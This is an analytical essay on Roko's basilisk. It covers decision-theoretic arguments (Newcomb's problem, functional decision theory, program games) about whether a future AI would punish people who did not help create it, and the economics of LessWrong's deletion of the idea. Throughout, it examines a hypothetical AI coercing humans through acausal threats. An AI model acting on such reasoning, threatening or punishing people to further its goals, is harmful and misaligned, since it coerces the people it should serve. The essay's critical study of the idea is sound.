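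Roko's argument was different. He worried that a benevolent AI would choose to punish people to further its goals, even though nobody had asked it to. Here the danger comes from the AI's builders, and the AI's ability to predict people doesn't matter. If the AI will punish even people who never knew about it, news of the project is a useful warning, as news of the threat was for the blackmailer's targets once he had committed himself.

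The coordination version also needs people to expect each other to support the same AI. A dictator on his way to power can appear in public, reward followers and punish opponents, but a hypothetical AI can do none of this. People who can imagine one punishing AI can also imagine worse ones, and if they switched sides whenever someone described a more frightening one, none would ever be built.

The builders would also need a reason to include the punishment. A group that wanted a superintelligence for its benefits could build one that punished nobody, so the threat would be useful only for recruiting. It might create opponents instead, as the commenter who predicted a mob with pitchforks understood, because anyone who learned of the plan early enough would be safer stopping the project than joining it.

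## Whether a future agent could have reason to carry out the threat

The basilisk's threat is empty under backward induction because punishing someone can't change what she has already done. This assumes that an agent should consider only what its act causes. Some decision theorists think it should also consider what others predicted it would do. On that view, a future AI could have reason to punish people even after it was too late to make them help.

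### Newcomb's problem

The disagreement goes back to a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman can take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already set the contents of box B, and he put the million in only if he expected her to leave box A behind.

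Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Nothing she does now can change what is in box B, and taking both boxes always gets her $1,000 more, so a causal decision theorist takes both. Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news. If she takes only box B, there is a 99% chance that it is full, so she expects $990,000. If she takes both, she expects $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only box B, and would do so even if the predictor were right only 51% of the time.

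In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% chose both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% chose one. Defenders of taking both say that the puzzle rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reply in *Functional Decision Theory* that the predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, not to how they reason.

Roko's AI would be in a similar position to the woman. People would already have decided whether to help it, perhaps by predicting what it would do, and punishing someone who refused would reduce its payoff by 1. An AI that followed causal decision theory would therefore not punish them, just as a causal decision theorist takes the extra $1,000.

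### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Suppose the woman plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological copy of herself in another room. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

A causal decision theorist defects, because she gains $1,000 by doing so whatever her copy does. Her copy reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because her cooperation is strong evidence that her copy will cooperate too, and each gets $1,000,000. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this prisoner's dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor's model of the chooser takes the place of the copy.

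Few people will ever face such a copy, but Conitzer and Oesterheld expect in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) that AI systems may well face copies or near-copies of themselves, because people often copy software.

### Telling a prediction from a coincidence

Someone who follows a logical decision theory also takes one box and cooperates with her copy, but for a different reason. She chooses as if her decision sets the output of every copy or accurate model of her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators. If both work, both will show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and you would learn nothing about one's color by repainting the other.

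The family includes Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and functional decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, presents functional decision theory and describes it as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's.

A thought experiment about an extortion letter shows how these theories differ from evidential decision theory. A woman has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't.

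An evidential decision theorist who gets this letter pays, because paying would prove that her house has no termites. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites. If one house in ten has them, people who pay lose $1,000 in the other nine cases. Followers of causal and functional decision theory both refuse.

### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's article on the basilisk explains Roko's idea with an example in which Alice lives now and Bob is an AI that will exist later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice has read Bob's source code, so she knows this before he exists. If she is certain that he will exist, she seems to have good reason to leave him the money.

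The threat fails if Bob follows causal decision theory, because Alice can see in his code that he won't punish her. But if he follows a logical decision theory, he can treat his own decision and Alice's model of it as the same calculation. He then compares a world where Alice correctly predicted that he would punish refusal with one where she correctly predicted that he wouldn't.

Bob would have to punish Alice after seeing that she had refused. In the closest version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills box B only if he thinks the player would leave the $1,000 behind after finding box B empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, a player who would leave it gets $990,990 on average, and one who would take it gets $11,000. But 1% of the time, the player who would leave the $1,000 finds box B empty and gets nothing. An AI that reasoned this way could carry out a threat that had already failed.

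For Bob's threat to work in this way, all of these have to be true:

- Alice models Bob accurately enough that she would have predicted something else if he were going to act differently.
- Bob knows this, and chooses as if his decision settles what her model of him shows.
- Alice is confident that he will actually punish her, and isn't just pretending that he will.

### What Alice would have to know

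Yudkowsky's main objection is again that the AI would rather be believed than carry out its threat. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would like to defect while the other expects cooperation. Bob defects by leaving Alice alone after she has made her choice.

In the basilisk game, Bob gets 20 if Alice helps and loses 1 if he punishes her. Suppose Alice has a 60% chance of helping if Bob is going to punish refusal. A policy of punishing is then worth 20 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4, or 11.6. A policy of sparing her is worth the same if she has a 58% chance of helping when Bob is going to spare her. In this example, Bob therefore has reason to carry out the threat only if a policy of punishing makes Alice more than 2 percentage points more likely to help.

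That is a small difference, so Alice wouldn't need to understand Bob perfectly. But if she has only a general idea of a powerful AI, the difference is zero.

A defender could argue that if all superintelligences reason alike, Alice can predict Bob without his code by working out what ideal reasoning recommends. She would then have to know whether ideal reasoners carry out threats like this one, which decision theorists haven't settled.

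Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. He thought that two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would want to. A person facing a future agent's threat has no such reason to make the effort, since she would only give the agent a motive to hurt her.

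### Whether refusal follows from the theory

Yudkowsky's other objection, which doesn't depend on Alice's ignorance, is that Bob gains nothing by threatening her if he knows she will refuse. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky described an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. But he was assuming at the time that people would refuse, and he wrote that his theory needed more work before anyone could prove this formally.

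Yudkowsky and Soares later worked through a blackmail case in which an agent following functional decision theory refuses to pay. The blackmailer has a secret that would cost both him and his target $1,000,000 if it came out. He can start a program that will publish it unless she pays him $1,000 within a day, and he can't stop the program once it starts. He predicts her perfectly and starts it only if he expects her to pay.

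Followers of causal and evidential decision theory pay, because by the time they get the blackmailer's letter they can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. A follower of functional decision theory considers what would be true if her decision procedure had a different output. The blackmailer predicts that output and sends the letter only if she would pay, so she refuses and never gets one.

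Her refusal depends on how accurate he is. Suppose he mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then loses her $900 on average and paying loses her $1,000, so she refuses, even with the letter in her hand. If his error rate is 0.11%, refusing loses her $1,100, so she pays. (The paper prints this rate as 0.011%, but that must be a slip, because at that rate refusing would lose her only $110.)

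The theory therefore permits paying blackmailers in some cases. It recommends refusal here because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the blackmailer threatens only people he expects will pay. If 1 blackmailer in 500 instead threatened everyone without predicting whether they would pay, refusing would cost the agent $2,000 on average, so she would pay every blackmailer who threatened her.

### Who settles on a policy first

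Bob's threat is harder to analyze because he and Alice each respond to a model of the other. In the next table, each of them chooses a policy. Alice's payoff comes first and accounts for the 95% chance that Bob never exists, while Bob's is calculated as if he exists.

| Alice's policy | Bob punishes refusal | Bob never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Help if Bob punishes refusal | −10, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Always refuse | −50, −1 | 0, 0 |

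This game has an equilibrium in which Bob punishes refusal and Alice helps, and another in which Alice always refuses and Bob never punishes. If Bob's policy is already fixed, Alice never does better by always refusing and may do much worse. Always refusing helps her only if Bob's policy depends on hers.

Functional decision theory doesn't determine whether a future agent's choice depends on the target's. Its user has to start with a diagram of what depends on what. In their blackmail example, Yudkowsky and Soares drew the blackmailer's choice as depending on the target's. If they had drawn the target's choice as depending on the blackmailer's, the target would have paid. They say that working out such diagrams from evidence is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

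In a commitment race, each side tries to commit to a policy before the other does. Yudkowsky has argued that only agents who act like idiots get into such races, because a sensible agent wouldn't give in to an unfair demand just because someone else committed to it earlier. He expects "whatever is the correct and sane version of this reasoning" to hold in every case. That is a prediction about an unfinished theory, so Bob could still claim that he had committed first.

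### What counts as blackmail

To follow a rule of accepting trades and refusing blackmail, Alice must also be able to tell them apart. Suppose Bob will give 600 to people who helped him and nothing to everyone else. Alice thinks there is a 5% chance that he will exist, so by helping she gains 30 on average and loses 10. This is a trade if Bob would otherwise have given nobody anything, but it is blackmail if he would otherwise have given everyone 600, because he is then threatening to withhold it. Alice would have to know what Bob would have done if he had never thought of influencing her, which is even harder to predict than what he will do.

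A follower of functional decision theory doesn't need a concept of blackmail, because she only compares the results of different policies. This also means she has no general rule against giving in, and she helps Bob whenever she calculates that doing so is the better policy.

LessWrong's article points out that an agent who can be trusted to keep a costly promise can also carry out a costly threat. According to the article, the best response is to commit to refusing all blackmail, and if timeless or updateless decision theory turned out to recommend giving in, that would suggest it wasn't the best theory. This makes resistance to blackmail a requirement for a good decision theory, but it doesn't show that any existing theory meets that requirement.

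### Whether hearing the threat would harm her

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a follower of functional decision theory never expects to lose by learning something. If so, the basilisk couldn't be an information hazard for her. The card game shows why the claim is attractive. Ann did worse after seeing the card because she couldn't credibly promise to ignore it. If Ben could predict her perfectly, she could ignore the card and always call red. Ben would then contradict her, and each would get 3 on average instead of 2.

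But the claim fails if someone treats people differently based on what they know. Suppose Bob spares anyone who has never heard of him and punishes everyone else who refuses, whatever he predicts about them. Hearing of him then lowers Alice's payoff from 0 to −10, as it did when a friend told her about a threat she had reason to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that their theory does well in "fair" problems, where results depend on what people do. They could call this problem unfair, but it is still the kind that Roko described.

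### What critics say about refusing

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a woman who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the woman will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay, because she is already being blackmailed, even though people who refuse to pay are less likely to be blackmailed in the first place.

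Functional decision theory recommends paying, as he does, more often than his example suggests. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a victim who follows the theory refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. If the rate is one in 100,000, refusing loses her $10 on average, so she pays.

Where they disagree, it is about how to measure success. Among 10,000 people who would refuse the $1,000 demand, a blackmailer with a 0.09% error rate would mistakenly threaten nine, who would lose $9 million in total. If all 10,000 were willing to pay, they would lose $10 million. Refusers therefore do better as a group, but each of the nine would have saved $999,000 by paying. Schwarz compares people who face the same choice, and by that measure causal decision theorists usually do better. He admits that he can't prove his measure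 is the right one.

A LessWrong user called dxu replied that the person holding the letter might not be real, and that if she refuses, she is probably a possibility that the blackmailer considered and rejected. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Dxu's argument is stronger if the blackmailer predicts her choice by simulating her in detail, because she might then be the simulation.

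Schwarz also objects that the theory is incomplete. A follower of the theory has to ask what would be true if her decision procedure gave an output that it doesn't give, which is like asking what would be true if 6,288 and 1,048 added up to something else. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of these questions, though they think people handle them reasonably well in practice. Alice would have to answer such a question to work out what Bob would do if she were someone who refused.

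Schwarz thinks people can resist blackmail without a new decision theory. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse under causal decision theory. In the basilisk game, Alice gets −10 if she helps and −50 if she refuses a Bob who is certain to punish her. She will therefore refuse if the humiliation of giving in would lower her payoff from helping by more than 40.

The philosopher William MacAskill writes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many people in the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, take functional decision theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not.

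### Programs that read each other

According to LessWrong's article, nobody has formally shown that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail, or in what situations one would. Nobody has formally defined an equilibrium without blackmail either, so Yudkowsky's claim that people can safely refuse is also unproved. Program games are a simpler setting where both outcomes, giving in and refusing, are easy to check.

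In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Conitzer and Oesterheld use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but it fails if the two programs differ by even one character.

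A sturdier program cooperates 1% of the time without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends after about 100 steps on average, and both cooperate. Someone who submits a program that always defects gets only 1.03 on average.

Suppose Alice and Bob play the basilisk game this way, and Bob's program punishes Alice if she refuses. Alice's program helps if Bob's has exactly that text, and otherwise refuses. She helps, so she gets −10 and Bob gets 20. If she switched to a program that refused, she would get −50. If Bob switched to a program that spared her, Alice's program would refuse and he would get 0. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form an equilibrium in which the threat works and Bob never has to carry it out.

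But there is also an equilibrium in which Alice submits a program that always refuses and Bob submits one that never punishes. Each gets 0. If Bob switched to punishing her, he would get −1, and if Alice switched to helping, she would get −10. So even when both sides can read each other perfectly, the rules don't determine whether the threat succeeds. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the same difficulty in repeated games, which have so many equilibria that players may not know which one to play.

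The result is clearer if only one player can read the other's program. If only Alice can read Bob's, he can submit a program that punishes refusal, and her best reply is to help. If Bob is the only one who can read, Alice can submit a program that always refuses, and his best reply is to leave her alone. People today can't read the code of an AI that nobody has written, but a future AI might learn a great deal about them from their records. They are therefore closer to Alice's position in the second case, where she can safely refuse.

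### Which theory an AI would follow

The threat also requires the AI to follow a logical decision theory, which the AI might not do. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that philosophers offer little guidance on how to build an AI that follows a particular decision theory. Some learning methods that researchers have tested lead to behavior closer to causal decision theory, and others to evidential decision theory.

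An AI that began with causal decision theory might decide to stop using it for some problems. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist would choose to abandon the theory in future problems like Newcomb's, because predictors would then treat her better. But she would keep using it in any such problem that had already begun, because changing herself can't change an earlier prediction.

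An AI that changed itself for this reason might carry out threats against people who could inspect it after the change. It would have no such reason to punish people who had predicted its behavior before it existed, unless punishing them would impress someone it still wanted to influence.

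## What deleting a dangerous idea tells those who notice

If hearing Roko's argument might harm people, the simplest precaution is to delete it. But moderators usually have a reason for deleting things, so people who notice a deletion learn something about the idea.

### How much a deletion reveals

Suppose people post 1,000 ideas on a forum, and 50 of them are potent, meaning that they could do real harm. The moderators recognize and delete all 50. They also delete 19 of the 950 harmless ideas, or 2%, by mistake or because the posts were rude. A reader who knows only that an idea has disappeared should think it is potent with probability:

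50 / (50 + 19) = 72%

Before the deletion, the reader would have put that probability at 5%. If the moderators delete more of the harmless ideas, each deletion reveals less:

| Harmless ideas deleted | Chance that a deleted idea is potent |
|---|---|
| 19 (2%) | 72% |
| 117 (12%) | 30% |
| 475 (50%) | 10% |
| 950 (all) | 5% |

Suppose someone who collects dangerous ideas would gain 10 by finding a potent one, and searching for a saved copy lowers his payoff by 3. He searches only if he thinks a deleted idea is more than 30% likely to be potent. If the moderators delete 19 harmless ideas, he searches. If they delete 117, he narrowly decides not to, but the forum loses 98 more harmless discussions. If they delete half of the harmless ideas, the forum loses another 358, and he still doesn't search.

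This protection is fragile because once he has given up, the moderators would like to stop deleting harmless ideas. If he expects them to stop, a deletion again becomes strong evidence that an idea is dangerous. The moderators could commit themselves to deleting harmless ideas too by publishing a rule against a whole topic and applying it without judging each post.

*Exploring the Streisand effect* makes a similar point about organizations that keep nearly everything secret, such as Apple and the NSA, since outsiders can't tell which of their secrets matter. But it warns that constant censorship can itself make people curious and lead them to resent the censor.

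Moderators can also hide the deletion. Jansen and Martin's *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* lists this among five tactics that censors use to reduce outrage. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* says that Reddit removes comments without telling their authors, who still see them in place. According to the commenter, a bot on one large Reddit forum removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Another commenter doubts that active users would miss such removals for long.

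Hidden deletion has its own drawbacks. Authors can't appeal against a decision they don't know about, and nobody can check the moderators' judgment. If a hidden deletion is discovered, it is also a stronger signal than an open one. "Exploring the Streisand effect" gives the example of British super-injunctions, court orders that forbid people even to mention that the orders exist. If one comes to light, people conclude that it must protect something worth knowing.

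### When a censor should expect to fail

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information spreads it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued to remove an aerial photograph of her house from an environmental activist's website. She lost the $50 million case, and according to *Censorship is Futile* (2014), the coverage brought the site more than a million visitors.

Hagenbach and Koessler (2017), in *The Streisand effect*, model a similar case as a signaling game. A star knows whether a published picture of her is embarrassing or neutral, and can censor it. Viewers see whether she censors it, and search harder if they expect it to be embarrassing. Censorship makes the picture harder to find but also gives viewers a reason to look.

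Suppose viewers find a star's picture 10% of the time if they think it is neutral. If they think it is embarrassing, they search harder and find it 60% of the time, or 30% if it is censored. If only stars with embarrassing pictures censored them, such a star would do better to leave her picture alone, because viewers would then assume it was neutral and find it 10% of the time instead of 30%. Hagenbach and Koessler show that when everyone is fully rational, censorship can't occur if people are unlikely to find a picture they believe is neutral.

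A star who overlooked the signal would expect censorship to cut the chance from 10% to 5%, when it raises the chance to 30%. Hagenbach and Koessler find that a star who doesn't fully understand the signal may make this kind of mistake in equilibrium, and that viewers who don't fully understand it react less to censorship, which makes censorship more likely.

### The ban on LessWrong

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied to Roko soon after the post appeared. He called Roko an idiot and told readers, partly in capital letters, not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving superintelligences a reason to carry out blackmail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about the blackmailers this way knew the necessary details. But he told onlookers that Roko's post "potentially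 gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things."

Yudkowsky then deleted Roko's post and the discussion below it, and banned the topic. Other users had promptly rejected the argument, so the deletion also removed the best evidence that they didn't believe it.

According to LessWrong's article, an anonymous editor of RationalWiki, a critical wiki, wrote a few months later that LessWrong was censoring an idea because merely knowing it made it more likely to come true, adding, "Yes they really do believe that." The passage later became a separate article. Because LessWrong users couldn't discuss the idea on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years.

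In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and David Auerbach wrote about it in the magazine *Slate*. He thought at least some LessWrong members accepted all the argument's premises. According to LessWrong's article, the outlets that made such claims cited no evidence except the moderation. Gwern, a LessWrong user, reported that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously.

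The deletion was good evidence that Yudkowsky saw some danger in the post, but he made the decision alone, so readers could infer little from it about what other users believed.

The ban lasted about five years. Moderators can still delete particularly poor discussions of the basilisk, but poor quality is a routine reason for deleting a post and doesn't suggest that the idea is dangerous.

Yudkowsky later explained his reaction on Reddit and called it foolish. He wrote that he had never thought Roko's version of the argument was right, but was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that could get people tortured had immediately posted it publicly online. Yudkowsky had thought at once of a class of similar ideas and feared that some unknown variant might work. He said he had no idea that his reaction would attract so much attention, so he resembles the star who overlooks the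 signal.

Some readers doubt this account. One commenter on "A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk" thinks the 2010 reply shows that Yudkowsky was scared and believed someone could make Roko's argument correct. Another answers that some of the words quoted against him were Roko's, and that Yudkowsky openly admits he was worried about variants of the argument. A third suspects he wanted publicity, but others point out that the site carried no advertising and the publicity was bad.

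Yudkowsky's 2010 reply and his later account are mostly consistent. In 2010 he treated the danger as serious enough to justify a ban while doubting that anyone could bring it about. But he didn't distinguish Roko's version from its variants then, so readers couldn't tell which of them worried him.

### The rule for ideas with no benefit

Yudkowsky later said that it didn't matter how likely the argument was to be true. He thought such ideas could only harm the people who knew them, so there was "no upside" to letting anyone see them.

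Let p be the probability that the idea is harmful and h the harm to each reader if it is. Let E₀ be the number of people who will read it if it stays up, E₁ the number who will read it if the moderator deletes it, and C the cost of deleting it. Deletion is worthwhile if:

p × h × (E₀ − E₁) > C

If deletion has no downside and reduces the number of readers, Yudkowsky's rule is correct, because the left side is then positive for any p above zero.

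If deletion costs anything, the probability matters again. Suppose 1,000 people would eventually read the post, 100 have read it when the moderator deletes it, and h is 100. A deletion that costs 9 is then worthwhile only if p is more than 1 in 10,000.

Deleting an idea may prevent useful discussion. Roko was warning people about a proposed AI design, and a commenter on "A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk" argues that LessWrong was the best place to do that because no private channel could have reached everyone who might build such an AI. Another commenter replies that people should first discuss a real danger privately, and that if the argument was harmless, it was also too weak to need discussion. A participant in the 2022 LessWrong thread "Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama" defends the ban similarly, arguing that if the idea was wrong, people were better off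 reading something else, and if it was right, it was dangerous.

This defense doesn't account for people who have already heard the idea. They benefit from reading why it is wrong, which they can't do if the moderator also deletes the objections. Discussion is also one of the main ways to find out whether an idea is wrong.

Yudkowsky says experts should not even explain why a supposed hazard fails, in case someone finds a way to make it work. He explained some of his objections to the basilisk reluctantly and kept others to himself. Unlike a company with a harmless product, an expert who follows this rule stays silent even if he can prove there is no danger, so outsiders can't tell him apart from someone who has no refutation.

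If readers had known about the rule in 2010, the deletion would have revealed much less. When a moderator deletes every idea of this kind, however implausible, deletion leaves the probability at 5%, as the last row of the table shows. But Yudkowsky didn't explain the rule in this way until later, and his angry reply made the post look exceptional.

The rule also fails if deletion increases the number of readers. Suppose 100,000 people hear about the deletion and 5% of them find a copy. The idea then reaches 5,100 people instead of 1,000, so deletion does harm at any p above zero. The more seriously a moderator takes the idea, the more reason they have not to delete it. In this example, deletion reduces exposure only if fewer than 18,000 people hear about it.

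### Whether censorship draws attention

"Censorship is Futile" examined internet bans in Pakistan and Turkey. Its title comes from the strongest version of the claim that censorship backfires. Other evidence is more mixed.

China blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In a sample of posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The block therefore reduced Instagram use, the opposite of a Streisand effect.

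But after the block, 53% as many people as before were still posting on Instagram. They needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets around the block and also opens other banned sites. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among China's iPhone downloads in a day. Twitter sign-ups in mainland China rose by more than 600% that day, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Hong Kong, where Instagram remained available, had no similar jump, so interest in the protests is unlikely to explain the increase. People also began reading blocked Wikipedia pages about Chinese politics.

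This side effect depended on habit, because people learned to evade the censors to keep using something they used every day. Deleting one forum post doesn't disrupt a habit, but closing a whole forum might.

Attention can also rise only briefly. In September 2022 the internet company Cloudflare stopped protecting Kiwi Farms, a forum associated with harassment, from attacks meant to knock it offline. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that searches for the forum rose sevenfold and traffic to its main web addresses doubled the next day. The extra attention fell sharply after a few days.

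When platforms ban people who break their rules, attention to them usually falls for much longer. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) estimated that, after 12 months, bans had reduced attention by 63% on Google (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and 43% on Wikipedia (24% to 57%). Temporary bans also reduced attention.

A platform can also leave material up but stop promoting it, which people are less likely to notice. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found that after YouTube changed its recommendations, people shared certain harmful or misleading videos less on other platforms, while sharing of mainstream news rose in comparison. The paper suggests that deleting popular videos is more likely to backfire. After YouTube removed one video, people kept reposting it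 and began sharing copies from another site.

Book bans provide some of the best evidence of a Streisand effect. George Mason University's *Book bans are not what they seem* (2025) describes research by Sabari Rajan Karmegam, who used library records from 38 states. Circulation of the 25 most-banned books rose 12% relative to similar unbanned books, and it rose even in states without bans.

Roko's post is more like these books than like a banned influencer. An influencer has to keep posting to hold people's attention, but anyone could copy Roko's argument or summarize it in a few sentences, and other websites were free to publish it.

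### The failures that people see

The 25 books attracted much more attention than most of the 1,600-plus titles that American schools and libraries removed in 2021 and 2022. Suppose all 1,600 had the same circulation beforehand, and each of the other 1,575 lost 5% of its readers. The average banned book would then have lost 4.7%, even though the 25 gained 12%.

The same bias affects well-known stories about censorship. A commenter on "A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk" points out that nobody hears about an idea if its censor succeeds. "Exploring the Streisand effect" notes that most coverage repeats about ten examples, and that almost none of the vast number of removal requests sent to Google cause a public backlash. It concludes that backfires large enough to reach the national news are probably very rare, though researchers have hardly tried to measure their frequency.

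Deletion can increase a post's total readership even if it rarely backfires. Suppose a moderator deletes 1,000 posts. In 990 cases, the deletion prevents 100 people from reading the post. In the other ten, news of the deletion spreads and each post gains 100,000 readers. Together, the deletions prevent 99,000 readings but cause a million. They would reduce the total only if each of the ten failures added fewer than 9,900 readers on average.

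A backfire can also do harm without reaching the news. "Exploring the Streisand effect" describes a diving company that sued the owners of a scuba forum over claims that its equipment was unsafe. The general public never heard of the case, but many divers did, and they were the people whose opinion mattered to the company. Similarly, if only a few hundred people have the skill to use a dangerous finding, a scandal within their field may be enough to alert them to it.

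### Distress that people have reported

The documented harm to readers is mainly distress. The first report is Roko's secondhand account of the nightmares at the Singularity Institute, and the person who had them remained anonymous. In the 2022 thread, another user recalls that people in 2010 spoke of severe reactions among several members. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, the basilisk had not harmed anyone in the way Roko described.

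Better evidence comes from Raemon, a LessWrong moderator who wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* in 2023. He reported that about once a month the moderators got a new user worried about the basilisk or a similar threat. That count leaves out anyone who worried without posting, and it doesn't measure how serious the distress was. According to the 2022 thread, someone asked about the basilisk about once a year on LessWrong and about once a week on a Reddit forum. Those figures probably include people who were just curious.

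Raemon found that explanations rarely helped. People replied with special cases the explanation hadn't covered, and searching for certainty seemed to make them more anxious. He recommended sleep, exercise, friends, a therapist, or something else to think about. He admitted that he didn't know what worked, because he had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried.

One commenter on his post had been thinking about such threats for about ten months and still felt stuck after reading several pages of reassurance. An essay Raemon had quoted to calm people scared this commenter more, because it suggested that agents could bargain by reasoning about each other without detailed simulations. Later, another user asked LessWrong for a single clear reason not to worry, received several, and raised further objections. This user thought that even a 1% chance of torture would be too high to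 ignore.

These reports are too few to show how often the argument causes distress, or whether the people affected were already anxious. But even a false argument can frighten people, so preventing nightmares was the stronger of Yudkowsky's two reasons for deleting the post. The risk of distress also makes the publicity matter more. If the argument badly frightens one reader in 1,000, a post with 1,000 readers would harm one person on average. If deleting the post raised the number of readers to 5,100, the argument would harm about five.
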